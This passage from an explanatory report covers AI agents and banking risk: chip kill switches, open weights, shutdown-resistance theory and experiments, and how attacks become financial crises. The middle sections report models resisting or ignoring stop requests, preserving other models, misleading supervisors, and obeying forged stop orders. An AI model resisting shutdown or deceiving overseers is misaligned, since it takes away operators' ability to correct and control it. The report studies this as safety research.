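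The chips would have to resist tampering by owners who could spend months taking them apart. The licensing body's secret key would need even better protection, since anyone who stole it could license any chip. The think tank noted that versions of the technology already existed but would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, but they put chip-based controls in their lowest category of readiness.

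The political obstacles may be just as large. The think tank suggested that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip contained the controls. Otherwise, buyers could choose chips without them. Governments may also refuse to buy chips that another country can switch off, especially for their banks. In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches and argued that building them into chips would help hackers.

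A licensing scheme would also do nothing about chips already sold without the necessary circuit. Their share of the total would shrink as companies bought new ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had needed a licence from the start of that period, the old chips would have provided only about a tenth of the total by the end, but that is still far more than a criminal group needs.

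Governments could impose controls on data centres without waiting for new chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting activity in them, including with kill switches for chips. A government could require large data centres to be able to shut down a given customer's machines at short notice. This would cover much of the computing power that criminals rent, but not machines in their own homes.

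### What defenders gain from open weights

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. Its staff first sent the attacker's commands to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The stolen credentials in the logs also never left the company's systems.

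Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The advice suits banks especially well, because their logs may contain customers' details that they can't send to an outside company. A model that a bank runs itself would also keep working if a developer withdrew its hosted model to stop an attack, or if the bank had to cut its own connection to the internet. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on investigators they had verified before an emergency.

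Open weights have other benefits. AISI notes that people can adapt the models to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument of Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also reports that Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A large bank can adapt faster than a hospital, but a small one that depends on outside suppliers may not.

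In July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. A ban could make companies stop hosting the models, leaving criminals fewer places to rent them. But it would not delete the copies people already had, and law-abiding defenders would be the first to stop using theirs. It would also have little power over Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models.

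A longer delay before releasing a model's weights would hurt defenders less than a ban on releasing them. If developers gave banks and software makers access to a new model six months before publishing its weights, defenders could use it to find and fix flaws, and everyone would still get the weights eventually. But each developer would have to trust its competitors to wait as well, and Z.ai waited only two weeks.

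## Would an AI system resist being shut down?

A shutdown order can also fail because the agent acts against it. To do this, the agent only has to pursue a task, recognise that a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, and have some way of preventing the shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need to be conscious or afraid of death.

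Many different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. For example, a trading agent that aims to make money and a payments agent that aims to clear a queue of invoices will both usually achieve more if they keep running.

### Does it depend on what the agent wants?

An agent may have several goals, and some may give it reason not to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Staying on may help an agent finish its task, but if the agent also cares about people's wishes, a request to stop changes which action is best. The request is also a warning that continuing may do harm. Thorstad concludes that the argument that agents would resist shutdown needs further assumptions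 about what they want and how much weight they give to each goal.

The answer also depends on training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a mathematical argument about agents in situations they never met in training. Many different goals could have produced the same good behaviour in training. Each of these goals that favours shutting down in the new situation can be paired with another that favours carrying on. If all these goals are equally likely, the agent has at most an even chance of preferring shutdown, and the chance falls as it has more alternatives.

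Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely. An AI model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. Similarly, a model that has learned to obey stop requests in many settings will probably obey them in some new ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem, arguing that we can infer little about how an agent will behave under the goals it has from how it would behave under most possible goals.

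These objections are reasonable, but Thorstad is disputing the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A bank can lose hundreds of millions of dollars to an agent that resists much less strongly. An agent might give people's wishes enough weight to accept shutdown when the alternative is a catastrophe, but still resist it until a batch of payments is finished.

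### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good may have a reason to accept being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple model. An agent is considering an action worth U to the person it works for, but it doesn't know U exactly. Switching the agent off is worth zero. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

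A perfect judge allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Writing E for the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, the agent's choice comes down to this:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = value of the agent's best choice on its own

Deferring to the judge is never worse for the AI system than acting without asking, because the judge blocks the bad outcomes and allows the good ones. Suppose an action's utility, U, is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected utility of 7. Deferring has an expected utility of 9, because the judge blocks the action when U is −20, which leaves a utility of 0.

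| Agent's choice | Contribution if the action is good | Contribution if the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × (−20) = −2 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a judge who errs with probability e | 9 × (1 − e) | −2 × e | 9 − 11e |

If the judge makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 7.9 and the agent should still ask. Once the error rate e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, acting without asking is better. An agent that is certain its action is worth +10 loses value by deferring to anyone who might ever wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

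The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to be trying to benefit the person who controls the off switch, and that person's decisions have to reflect what is good for them. The game also has only one decision, and asking carries no penalty. If waiting for an answer reduced the agent's payoff by 2 points in the example, even a perfect judge would give it no advantage. This could easily happen in trading, where an opportunity may disappear before anyone replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that an agent with another way to learn what the person wants might do better to prevent the shutdown, gather that information and then decide.

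Later versions of the game relax some of these assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is not fully rational, an agent without any uncertainty will disable its switch, and an uncertain agent may still not defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how an engineer has to make the agent uncertain enough to defer, but not so unsure of what people want that it keeps asking and gets little done. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the agent each know things the other doesn't, which makes it harder to predict when the agent will defer.

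A bank could use these ideas for its own agents by training them to treat a stop order as evidence that something is wrong. They offer no protection against a thief's agent, because that agent is trying to benefit the thief, and the bank's wish to stop it is no evidence that the thief would want it to stop.

### Can engineers build an agent that accepts correction?

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs a broken safety measure, or at least reports it. It also keeps itself correctable as it changes and creates other agents.

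Even a simplified version of this proved difficult. Soares and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would make an agent stop when someone pressed its shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The rule also had to ensure that any agents it built would obey the button, and that it would otherwise do its job well.

The obvious rule is to give the agent points for shutting down when told to, but choosing how many is hard. Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it keeps working, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. It could reduce that chance to 10% by giving up 5 points.

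In this example, an AI agent gets 100 points for finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can give up 5 points of work to change that chance to 10% or 90%. If it gets 50 points for shutting down, it averages 75 points by leaving the button alone and 90.5 by making a press less likely, so it tries to prevent shutdown. If it gets 120 points for shutting down, it averages 110 by leaving the button alone and 117.5 by making a press more likely, so it tries to cause shutdown. The agent has no incentive to interfere only if the shutdown reward is between about 89 and 101 points, and that range narrows as interference requires giving up fewer points.

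An agent that gains too much from being shut down could also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that it might do harm on purpose so that somebody shuts it down. At a bank, for example, it might send a few alarming payments. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that the risk of such manipulation is less serious than it looks.

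Soares and colleagues discuss making an agent's reward for being shut down equal to what it could have achieved by continuing, so that it is indifferent to the shutdown button. But an indifferent agent also has no particular reason to keep the button working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best outcome of this approach as an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off.

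Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking its shutdown button doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has a reason to search for harmful actions that the penalties don't cover. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about what people want is a complete answer. An agent that is unsure what satisfies people might investigate and conclude that drugs do. It may then resist when people try to stop it from drugging them, because its programmers gave it the wrong way of working out what people want. None of the rules Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

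Sub-agents make shutdown harder. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only when any sub-agents have stopped too, and treats this requirement separately from the agent's decision to obey. A payments agent could accept an order to stop and still leave a sub-agent sending money.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes avoiding the problem of choosing exactly the right reward by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A trading agent would prefer a profitable hour to an unprofitable one, and a profitable day to an unprofitable one, but would have no preference between an hour and a day. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between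 them at random.

Lacking a preference in this sense differs from ordinary indifference. If an agent is indifferent between running for an hour and running for a day, adding one dollar to the day's profit makes it prefer the day, and it may then resist being stopped after an hour. Thornley's agent would still choose between the two at random, however much money was added to either.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being stopped after an hour, in which case it earns 10. Otherwise it runs all day and earns 100. It can spend 1 on interference to reduce the chance of an early stop to 10%. An ordinary agent interferes because doing so raises its average net earnings from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent ignores the change in the chance of being stopped. Interfering would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 99 instead of 100 in a long one, so it doesn't interfere.

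To train such an agent, Thornley proposes giving it less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then earns the most reward by choosing at random. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this method to train agents to collect coins in simple grid-shaped worlds. The agents chose run lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

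Thorstad's main objection is that longer runs are often better for the people an agent works for. In one of the grid worlds, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. Thornley's agent declines half the time, however many more coins it could collect. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and doubts it is worth accepting before researchers know how common resistance is. A bank could avoid some of the loss by setting the length of each run itself, so that the agent has no choice about it.

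Another worry is that someone could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of trades, until it paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it.

Thornley's agent also has no reason to avoid interfering with shutdown when it would give up nothing by doing so. If the agent had a good reason to create another agent, its neutrality would not guarantee that the new agent was neutral too. Thornley presents the method as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that always do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

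### The Palisade experiments

For years, researchers could study shutdown resistance only in theory or in very simple programs. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested thirteen leading language models for it. They ran more than 100,000 trials in total, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

In the set-up Thorstad describes, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would run a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

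OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction made clear that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

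The position of the instruction also mattered. Operators normally put standing rules in a system prompt, a message that the model is supposed to rank above what users type. Perez reports that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. This is awkward for banks, which would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

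Thorstad thinks the experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. They covered only one kind of task, in which continuing did no serious harm, and with clear instructions a large problem remained in only one of the thirteen models. Thorstad also points out that the high initial rates of resistance are less surprising because the models had an assignment to complete and, at first, no reason to think the shutdown was important. But an operator may well forget to explain in advance why a future shutdown would matter.

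### Were the models just following unclear instructions?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation in a similar experiment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions and counting how often the model accepted the shutdown immediately.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
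| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than complying as a failure, including when the model tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, so the first figure doesn't mean that the model fought the shutdown 93% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

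The threat of replacement did not make the models resist, as it should have if survival had been their main goal. Google DeepMind concluded that they were confused about which instruction took priority. They may also not have treated the shutdown as real. Even when the researchers had told Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown, it sometimes failed to comply, and in 89% of those runs its reasoning questioned whether the message was part of the puzzle.

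Palisade's clearer instructions had not removed all resistance, and Google DeepMind found that they worked less well than its own wording. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, or that the models had no preference for staying on. Even with a perfect score in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that stopped 10,000 runs a day would see about 30 failures a day.

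A commenter on the post disputed that unclear instructions were the real cause, arguing that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task but, for now, usually give more weight to an explicit order. If so, instructions can correct one bad behaviour at a time, but the same reasoning may produce others that nobody has thought to forbid. The commenter expected this reasoning to grow stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks.

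A reply to that comment distinguished a model's tendency to finish its current task from a general tendency to preserve itself. The tendency to finish the task is enough to explain the results, so the experiment provides little evidence of self-preservation. The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do after it finishes its task. During the task, however, either tendency could keep an agent running after someone has told it to stop.

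### What newer tests found

Perez cites a later benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the less common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16%. Earlier laboratory tests that put models under heavy pressure produced much higher rates. Perez stresses that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in real use, and that models often suspect they are being tested.

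The most detailed results from 2026 come from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. In 63,000 tests on seven models, they inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents doing software work and observed how the model responded. The request might cite a cancelled task, for example, or an emergency elsewhere that needed the computers. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator.

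Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents use a computer's command line. The rate was 1.4% in tests based on recordings of real developers at work.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid false stop requests in files and other data that the agents read. The correct response was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

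| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

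Most models did much better when they could check who was asking them to stop. Without a check, a model that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage, and one that distrusts them may ignore its real operator. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A thief could use the same weakness to switch off a bank's fraud-detection agent.

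Models sometimes failed to stop even after checking the signature. In the tests based on real developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, but these cases made up less than 1% of all the requests in those tests.

On Terminal-Bench, the models' most common reason for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious, though few of them checked it. Other reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. After a warning that its budget was running out and that it should stop, Kimi K3 decided to hurry and complete its work. Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reveal why a model behaved as it did. About half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation.

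In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model continued its task and neither refused nor asked for more time. Monitoring software that checked only for open refusals would have missed these failures.

These tests are closer to everyday work than Palisade's maths problems, but they involve software tasks, and the commands that models proposed on the two benchmarks were never run. Newer models may behave differently. The results suggest that general rebellion is unlikely in ordinary work, but they show that operators can't count on every agent to stop when asked.

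In research at the University of California, models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behaviour or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A bank that uses one agent to supervise and stop another should test whether the supervisor will stop the other agent.

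### When resistance would matter to a bank

A bank will rarely ask an outside thief's agent to stop. It blocks the agent at the gateway, and the block works or fails whether or not the agent would have obeyed an order. The attack can continue if the agent finds another way in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept looking for one, although nothing suggests that they were trying to survive.

Resistance matters more with a bank's own agents, and most of all when an agent can affect whether it is shut down. An agent that manages credentials might be able to restore its own access. One that writes the summaries staff read during an incident could influence whether they order a shutdown. Perez notes that models in experiments have misled the people supervising them, including in a case study of financial agents facing dismissal. Such an agent adds to the detection and decision times in the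 loss formula, even if the cut-off itself takes only seconds.

The outside controls described earlier remove much of this risk, unless staff rely only on information from the agent to decide when to use them. Staff also have to use them promptly. Suppose a faulty payments agent is sending $5 million a minute to the wrong accounts. Staff tell it to stop, wait five minutes to see whether it does, and then end its process from outside. The wait costs $25 million, whether the agent kept going to avoid being shut down, to finish a nearly complete batch, or because it doubted that the message was genuine.

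If a bank tells 1,000 copies of an agent to stop and only 1% carry on, ten are still running. If the copies had shared the $5 million a minute equally, those ten would send $50,000 a minute. But copies of one model with the same instructions may all misread a message the same way, so the bank can't assume that only a few will fail. In one set of ShutdownMod tests, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, though its overall failure rate in that set was 6.1%.

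Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether an AI system is working against its controllers. Automatic circuit breakers are suitable for accidental harm, such as many agents competing so fast that they drain a market of liquidity, because the problem ends once the agents can no longer affect one another. A system that adapts to each block requires increasingly strong measures.

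Staff may not know at first whether an agent is resisting shutdown or just continuing its task, because it can send the same payments in either case. They can end the process from outside immediately, without settling that question, and examine the agent's reasons afterwards.

Banks can also test their agents before an emergency, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real incident. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to spot a test when it was made from real developers' conversations than when it was made from a benchmark. A bank could therefore take recordings of its own payments agents at work, insert a signed stop order at different points, and run the test in a copy of its systems where no money can move.

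## When would a contained attack still cause a financial crisis?

Even if an agent stops as soon as it is told to, people may keep reacting to what it did. If an attack makes a bank miss payments, the firms it owes money to may protect themselves by holding on to cash before the bank can explain what happened. If enough of them do this, even healthy firms may be unable to pay their debts. Economists call the resulting crisis systemic if it damages the wider economy, for example because banks stop lending to ordinary businesses.

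Danielsson argues that even costly attacks rarely become systemic. The exception is a "double coincidence", in which an attack lands while the financial system is already under stress. Whether a crisis follows then depends more on the state of the system than on the size of the attack.

Suppose the earlier theft of $5 million a minute hits a single bank, which takes 65 minutes to stop it and loses $325 million. On an ordinary day, the bank can absorb a loss of $500 million, so it survives. During a crisis, after it has lost money on its investments and some of its lenders have left, it can absorb only $200 million. The theft reaches that limit in 40 minutes, so the same 65-minute response is 25 minutes too late.

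*Cyber risk as systemic risk* (Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae, 2016) describes a hypothetical failure of a country's cash machines, or even its whole payment system, that lasts a few days. In normal times, people would be annoyed but would expect the authorities to fix the problem. On October 1, 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, people were withdrawing cash from their banks, and the eurozone and the UK may have been only hours from running out of it. The same failure at that point might have caused a panic.

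The article also distinguishes a crisis's trigger from its root cause, which is usually excessive risk-taking by financial firms. A cyber attack can only be the trigger. Shutting down the agent removes the trigger but leaves the debts and bad investments that made the system fragile.

### Chance, patience and design

An attack can coincide with a crisis by chance. Danielsson and colleagues calculate that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis about once every 42 years. If the worst phase lasts four weeks, an attack on a random day has roughly a 1 in 550 chance of falling within it. With one serious attack a year, this would happen about once in 550 years, but with twenty a year it would happen about once in 27 years.

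AI could increase the number of serious attacks by making them cheaper. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full attack on a company network costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Claude Mythos Preview, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. But the cheaper models are less capable, and breaking into a network is only one step towards disrupting a bank.

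Defenders would also be busy if an attack came during a crisis. Officials would be in emergency meetings about failing banks, and the banks' crisis teams would be looking for funding. Detection and decision times in the loss formula would both grow, even if the kill switch worked perfectly.

An attacker with hidden access to a payment system could wait to strike until the financial system is under stress. Signs of stress are easy to see, including sharp price swings, high borrowing costs for banks and heavy use of central bank loans. In 2016, Danielsson and colleagues thought the attacker might have to keep the access for years or decades, through every software update and password change. Milder episodes of stress come more often than full crises, so the wait could be shorter.

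The attacker can also create the stress. Danielsson's examples are selling heavily in a market with few buyers, spreading a false report that a bank is failing, or disabling a smaller institution first. The attacker launches the main attack once firms begin to doubt one another. Because the first stage looks like an ordinary market event, the defenders may contain it and think the incident is over.

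The 2016 article raises an objection to this last case. It argues that only the largest states could deliberately cause a systemic crisis, and that such a state might be able to cause one just as easily by threatening world trade or seizing foreign assets. The cyber attack might then add little.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, takes a combined attack more seriously. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a scenario in which a state uses an AI model to attack payment and settlement systems while spreading disinformation. The state also leaks the model so that criminals can join in. Shutting down the state's own agents would not stop the criminals. The ESRB does not say how likely this hypothetical scenario is.

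### Why past success can mislead

Each time banks absorb an attack, they and their supervisors become more confident that the banks can handle attacks of that size. But if those attacks all came in calm periods, banks and supervisors have learned little about what the same attack would do in a crisis. Danielsson therefore thinks it is a mistake to rate cyber threats by severity alone, and wants authorities to plan for an attack at the worst possible moment.

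The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats* similarly cites the economist Hyman Minsky's argument that long periods of stability make people less cautious. According to the ESRB, stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. AI could weaken both conditions, since many banks use the same software and a single flaw could let attackers into several at once.

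The European Central Bank (ECB) found deficiencies in cybersecurity or other technology at 92% of the lenders it reviewed (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Some deficiencies may be minor, so these lenders are not necessarily easy to break into.

### How one missing payment spreads

Banks rely on incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones. Suppose four banks each hold $200 million in cash. Bank A owes $1 billion to B, B owes $1 billion to C, C owes $1 billion to D, and D owes $1 billion to A. Each bank is owed as much as it owes, so none is in trouble. On an ordinary day, they pay in instalments of $200 million, passing the same cash round the circle five times.

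One morning, an agent corrupts A's payment records. A's staff lock the agent out by noon, but until they repair the records A can receive money and not send any. The failure then spreads as follows:

1. B does not receive its $1 billion from A. It has only its own $200 million to send to C.
2. C adds its own cash and sends $400 million to D. D does the same and sends $600 million to A.
3. All $800 million of the banks' cash is now stuck at A, and $2.8 billion of payments have not arrived.
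4. The other banks cannot tell whether A has a technical fault or has run out of money. If A is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns, they may never get their money back.
5. The next time a payment is late, each bank keeps its cash until it knows more. Banks that were ready to pay now look as though they can't.

| What happens | Payments completed | Payments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $4 billion | None |
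| A cannot send; the others pay what they can | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| A cannot send; the others hold on to their cash | None | $4 billion |
| A cannot send; the central bank lends B $800 million and the others pay normally | $3 billion | $1 billion |

In the second case, the technical fault causes all the missed payments. In the third, another $1.2 billion in payments is missed because of fear. In both cases the agent has been locked out since noon, so a faster kill switch would help only if it stopped the agent before it damaged the records.

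Missed payments can also stop trades in shares and bonds from settling. A firm that expected cash for its bonds may have to sell something else in a hurry, which pushes prices down and causes losses at firms with no connection to A. Danielsson lists uncertainty about payments, hoarding of cash and failed settlement as the ways a cyber attack deepens a crisis. On a calm day, B would probably phone A, hear about the fault and wait, but during a crisis B may suspect that the fault is an excuse for not paying.

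The central bank can keep an operational failure from becoming a financial crisis by lending to the affected bank. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to send out government bonds it was handling for customers, although it still had to pay for those coming in. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The bank was solvent and had good collateral, and the fault did not cause a crisis.

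### From a false report to a bank run

A false report can have the same effect as a real failure. In the Great Stock Exchange Fraud of 1814, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with news that Napoleon was dead, and prices on the London market rose until people discovered the hoax. Danielsson argues that a convincing fake video of a failing bank could now start a run within seconds, before anyone could check it. Stopping the agent that made the video would not change the minds of people who had already seen it. The bank would have to persuade them the video was false while other customers were withdrawing money.

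The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how fast a run can be even without AI agents. The bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. On Wednesday, March 8, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Investors advised companies to move their money, and on Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by Friday, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion.

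If Thursday's withdrawals were spread over ten hours, about $70 million left every minute, 14 times the rate of the hypothetical theft. Customers authorised every payment, so there was no intruder to shut out.

The bank's bonds really had lost value as interest rates rose, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, because U.S. deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank. Most banks are less exposed, so a false report about a healthy bank might well fail to start a run. But if several banks had just announced losses, customers would more readily believe a false report about another.

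The authorities also had a weekend to respond. On Sunday, March 12, they promised to protect all of the bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans of up to a year against bonds valued at face value. If customers' agents could withdraw money through instant payments at any hour, another bank might fail before Monday.

### Would AI shorten a crisis to minutes?

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. In the paper's model, each investor must either "run", by selling assets or withdrawing money, or "stay". Staying costs c, and it brings in b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is larger than the system can withstand.

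People are slow, so they get out successfully only with probability p, whereas AI systems always succeed. If AI systems make up a share µ of investors, the model predicts a crisis whenever the share of withdrawals the system can withstand is below this threshold:

crisis threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − µ) × p + µ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.30, so a system that can withstand the loss of 35% of its investors is safe. If half the investors are AIs, the threshold rises to 0.40. The same system then collapses because everyone has more reason to leave early, even though it can still withstand a 35% loss.

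AI has two further effects in the model. First, better information makes investors more likely to agree about whether a crisis is coming, so either almost everybody runs or almost nobody does. Second, if firms' AI systems use the same data and similar models, each can expect the others to react to a warning in the same way, so they may all run from a financial system that would have survived if they had stayed. The AI systems don't have to communicate to do this, because each can see the others' sales in market prices.

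In the same model, AI calms markets when shocks are small. An AI system that correctly judges a fall in prices to be temporary will hold its assets or buy more. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect markets to be calmer on most days but crises to be worse when they happen.

These results are theoretical. The equation does not include time, so the step from "days or weeks" to "minutes or hours" is based on how fast software can act and on events such as the 2010 flash crash. The shorter timescale would apply best to sales and withdrawals that software can complete alone. Bad loans would still take months or years to turn into losses.

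Past events support some of the model's assumptions. Danielsson notes that when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, which sold last, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. People made those decisions, so the case confirms that firms lose less by leaving first, but it is weak evidence about AI. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite an experiment in which simple learning programs kept prices high in a simulated market by reacting to one another's prices. This shows that programs can coordinate without communicating, though setting prices is very different from withdrawing money from a bank.

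Nobody has yet measured how AI agents behave in a real financial crisis. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech on November 16, 2026, that traders using a few similar models might respond alike to new information. He also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Firms may also give the same model different instructions. A bank with plenty of cash and one that is short of it could reasonably act on the same forecast in opposite ways.

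### When customers' agents move the deposits

Barr also warned that customers' agents might move deposits automatically when they found a better interest rate or signs that a bank was in trouble. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's report on the speech, adds that a bank run caused by such transfers could take minutes. Apollo's economist had suggested the interest-rate scenario.

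Deposit insurance does much more to prevent withdrawals caused by fear than withdrawals made to earn more interest. A customer whose savings are fully insured has little reason to leave a failing bank, but would still earn $780 more a year by moving $20,000 from an account that pays 0.1% to one that pays 4%. Most people don't bother to move, and banks' business depends partly on this.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $15 billion in cash, and AI agents manage a fifth of the deposits. If the agents all find the same better rate elsewhere one morning and move the deposits, the bank must pay out $20 billion and is $5 billion short by midday. If customers had moved the same amount over a year, the bank could have raised its own rate or sold some bonds gradually.

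The withdrawn money would arrive at other banks, which could lend some of it back. The central bank could also lend against the first bank's bonds. On a calm day, the first bank would face higher costs but would probably survive. During a crisis, other banks might refuse to lend because they couldn't tell whether the agents had moved the money to get a better rate or because the agents had detected a problem. Human customers might also see the withdrawals and move their own money, which pausing the agents would not prevent.

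For now, several of the largest U.S. banks refuse to let outside agents move money, so this kind of run remains hypothetical. Barr called for checks that a customer has agreed to each specific action, along with technical limits on what agents can do. If agents had to ask before every transfer, a run could go no faster than customers replied. Banks could also limit how much money agents move in a day. Setting such limits in advance would be safer, because customers might see a new limit during a run as proof that the bank was out of money.

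### What usually stops a panic

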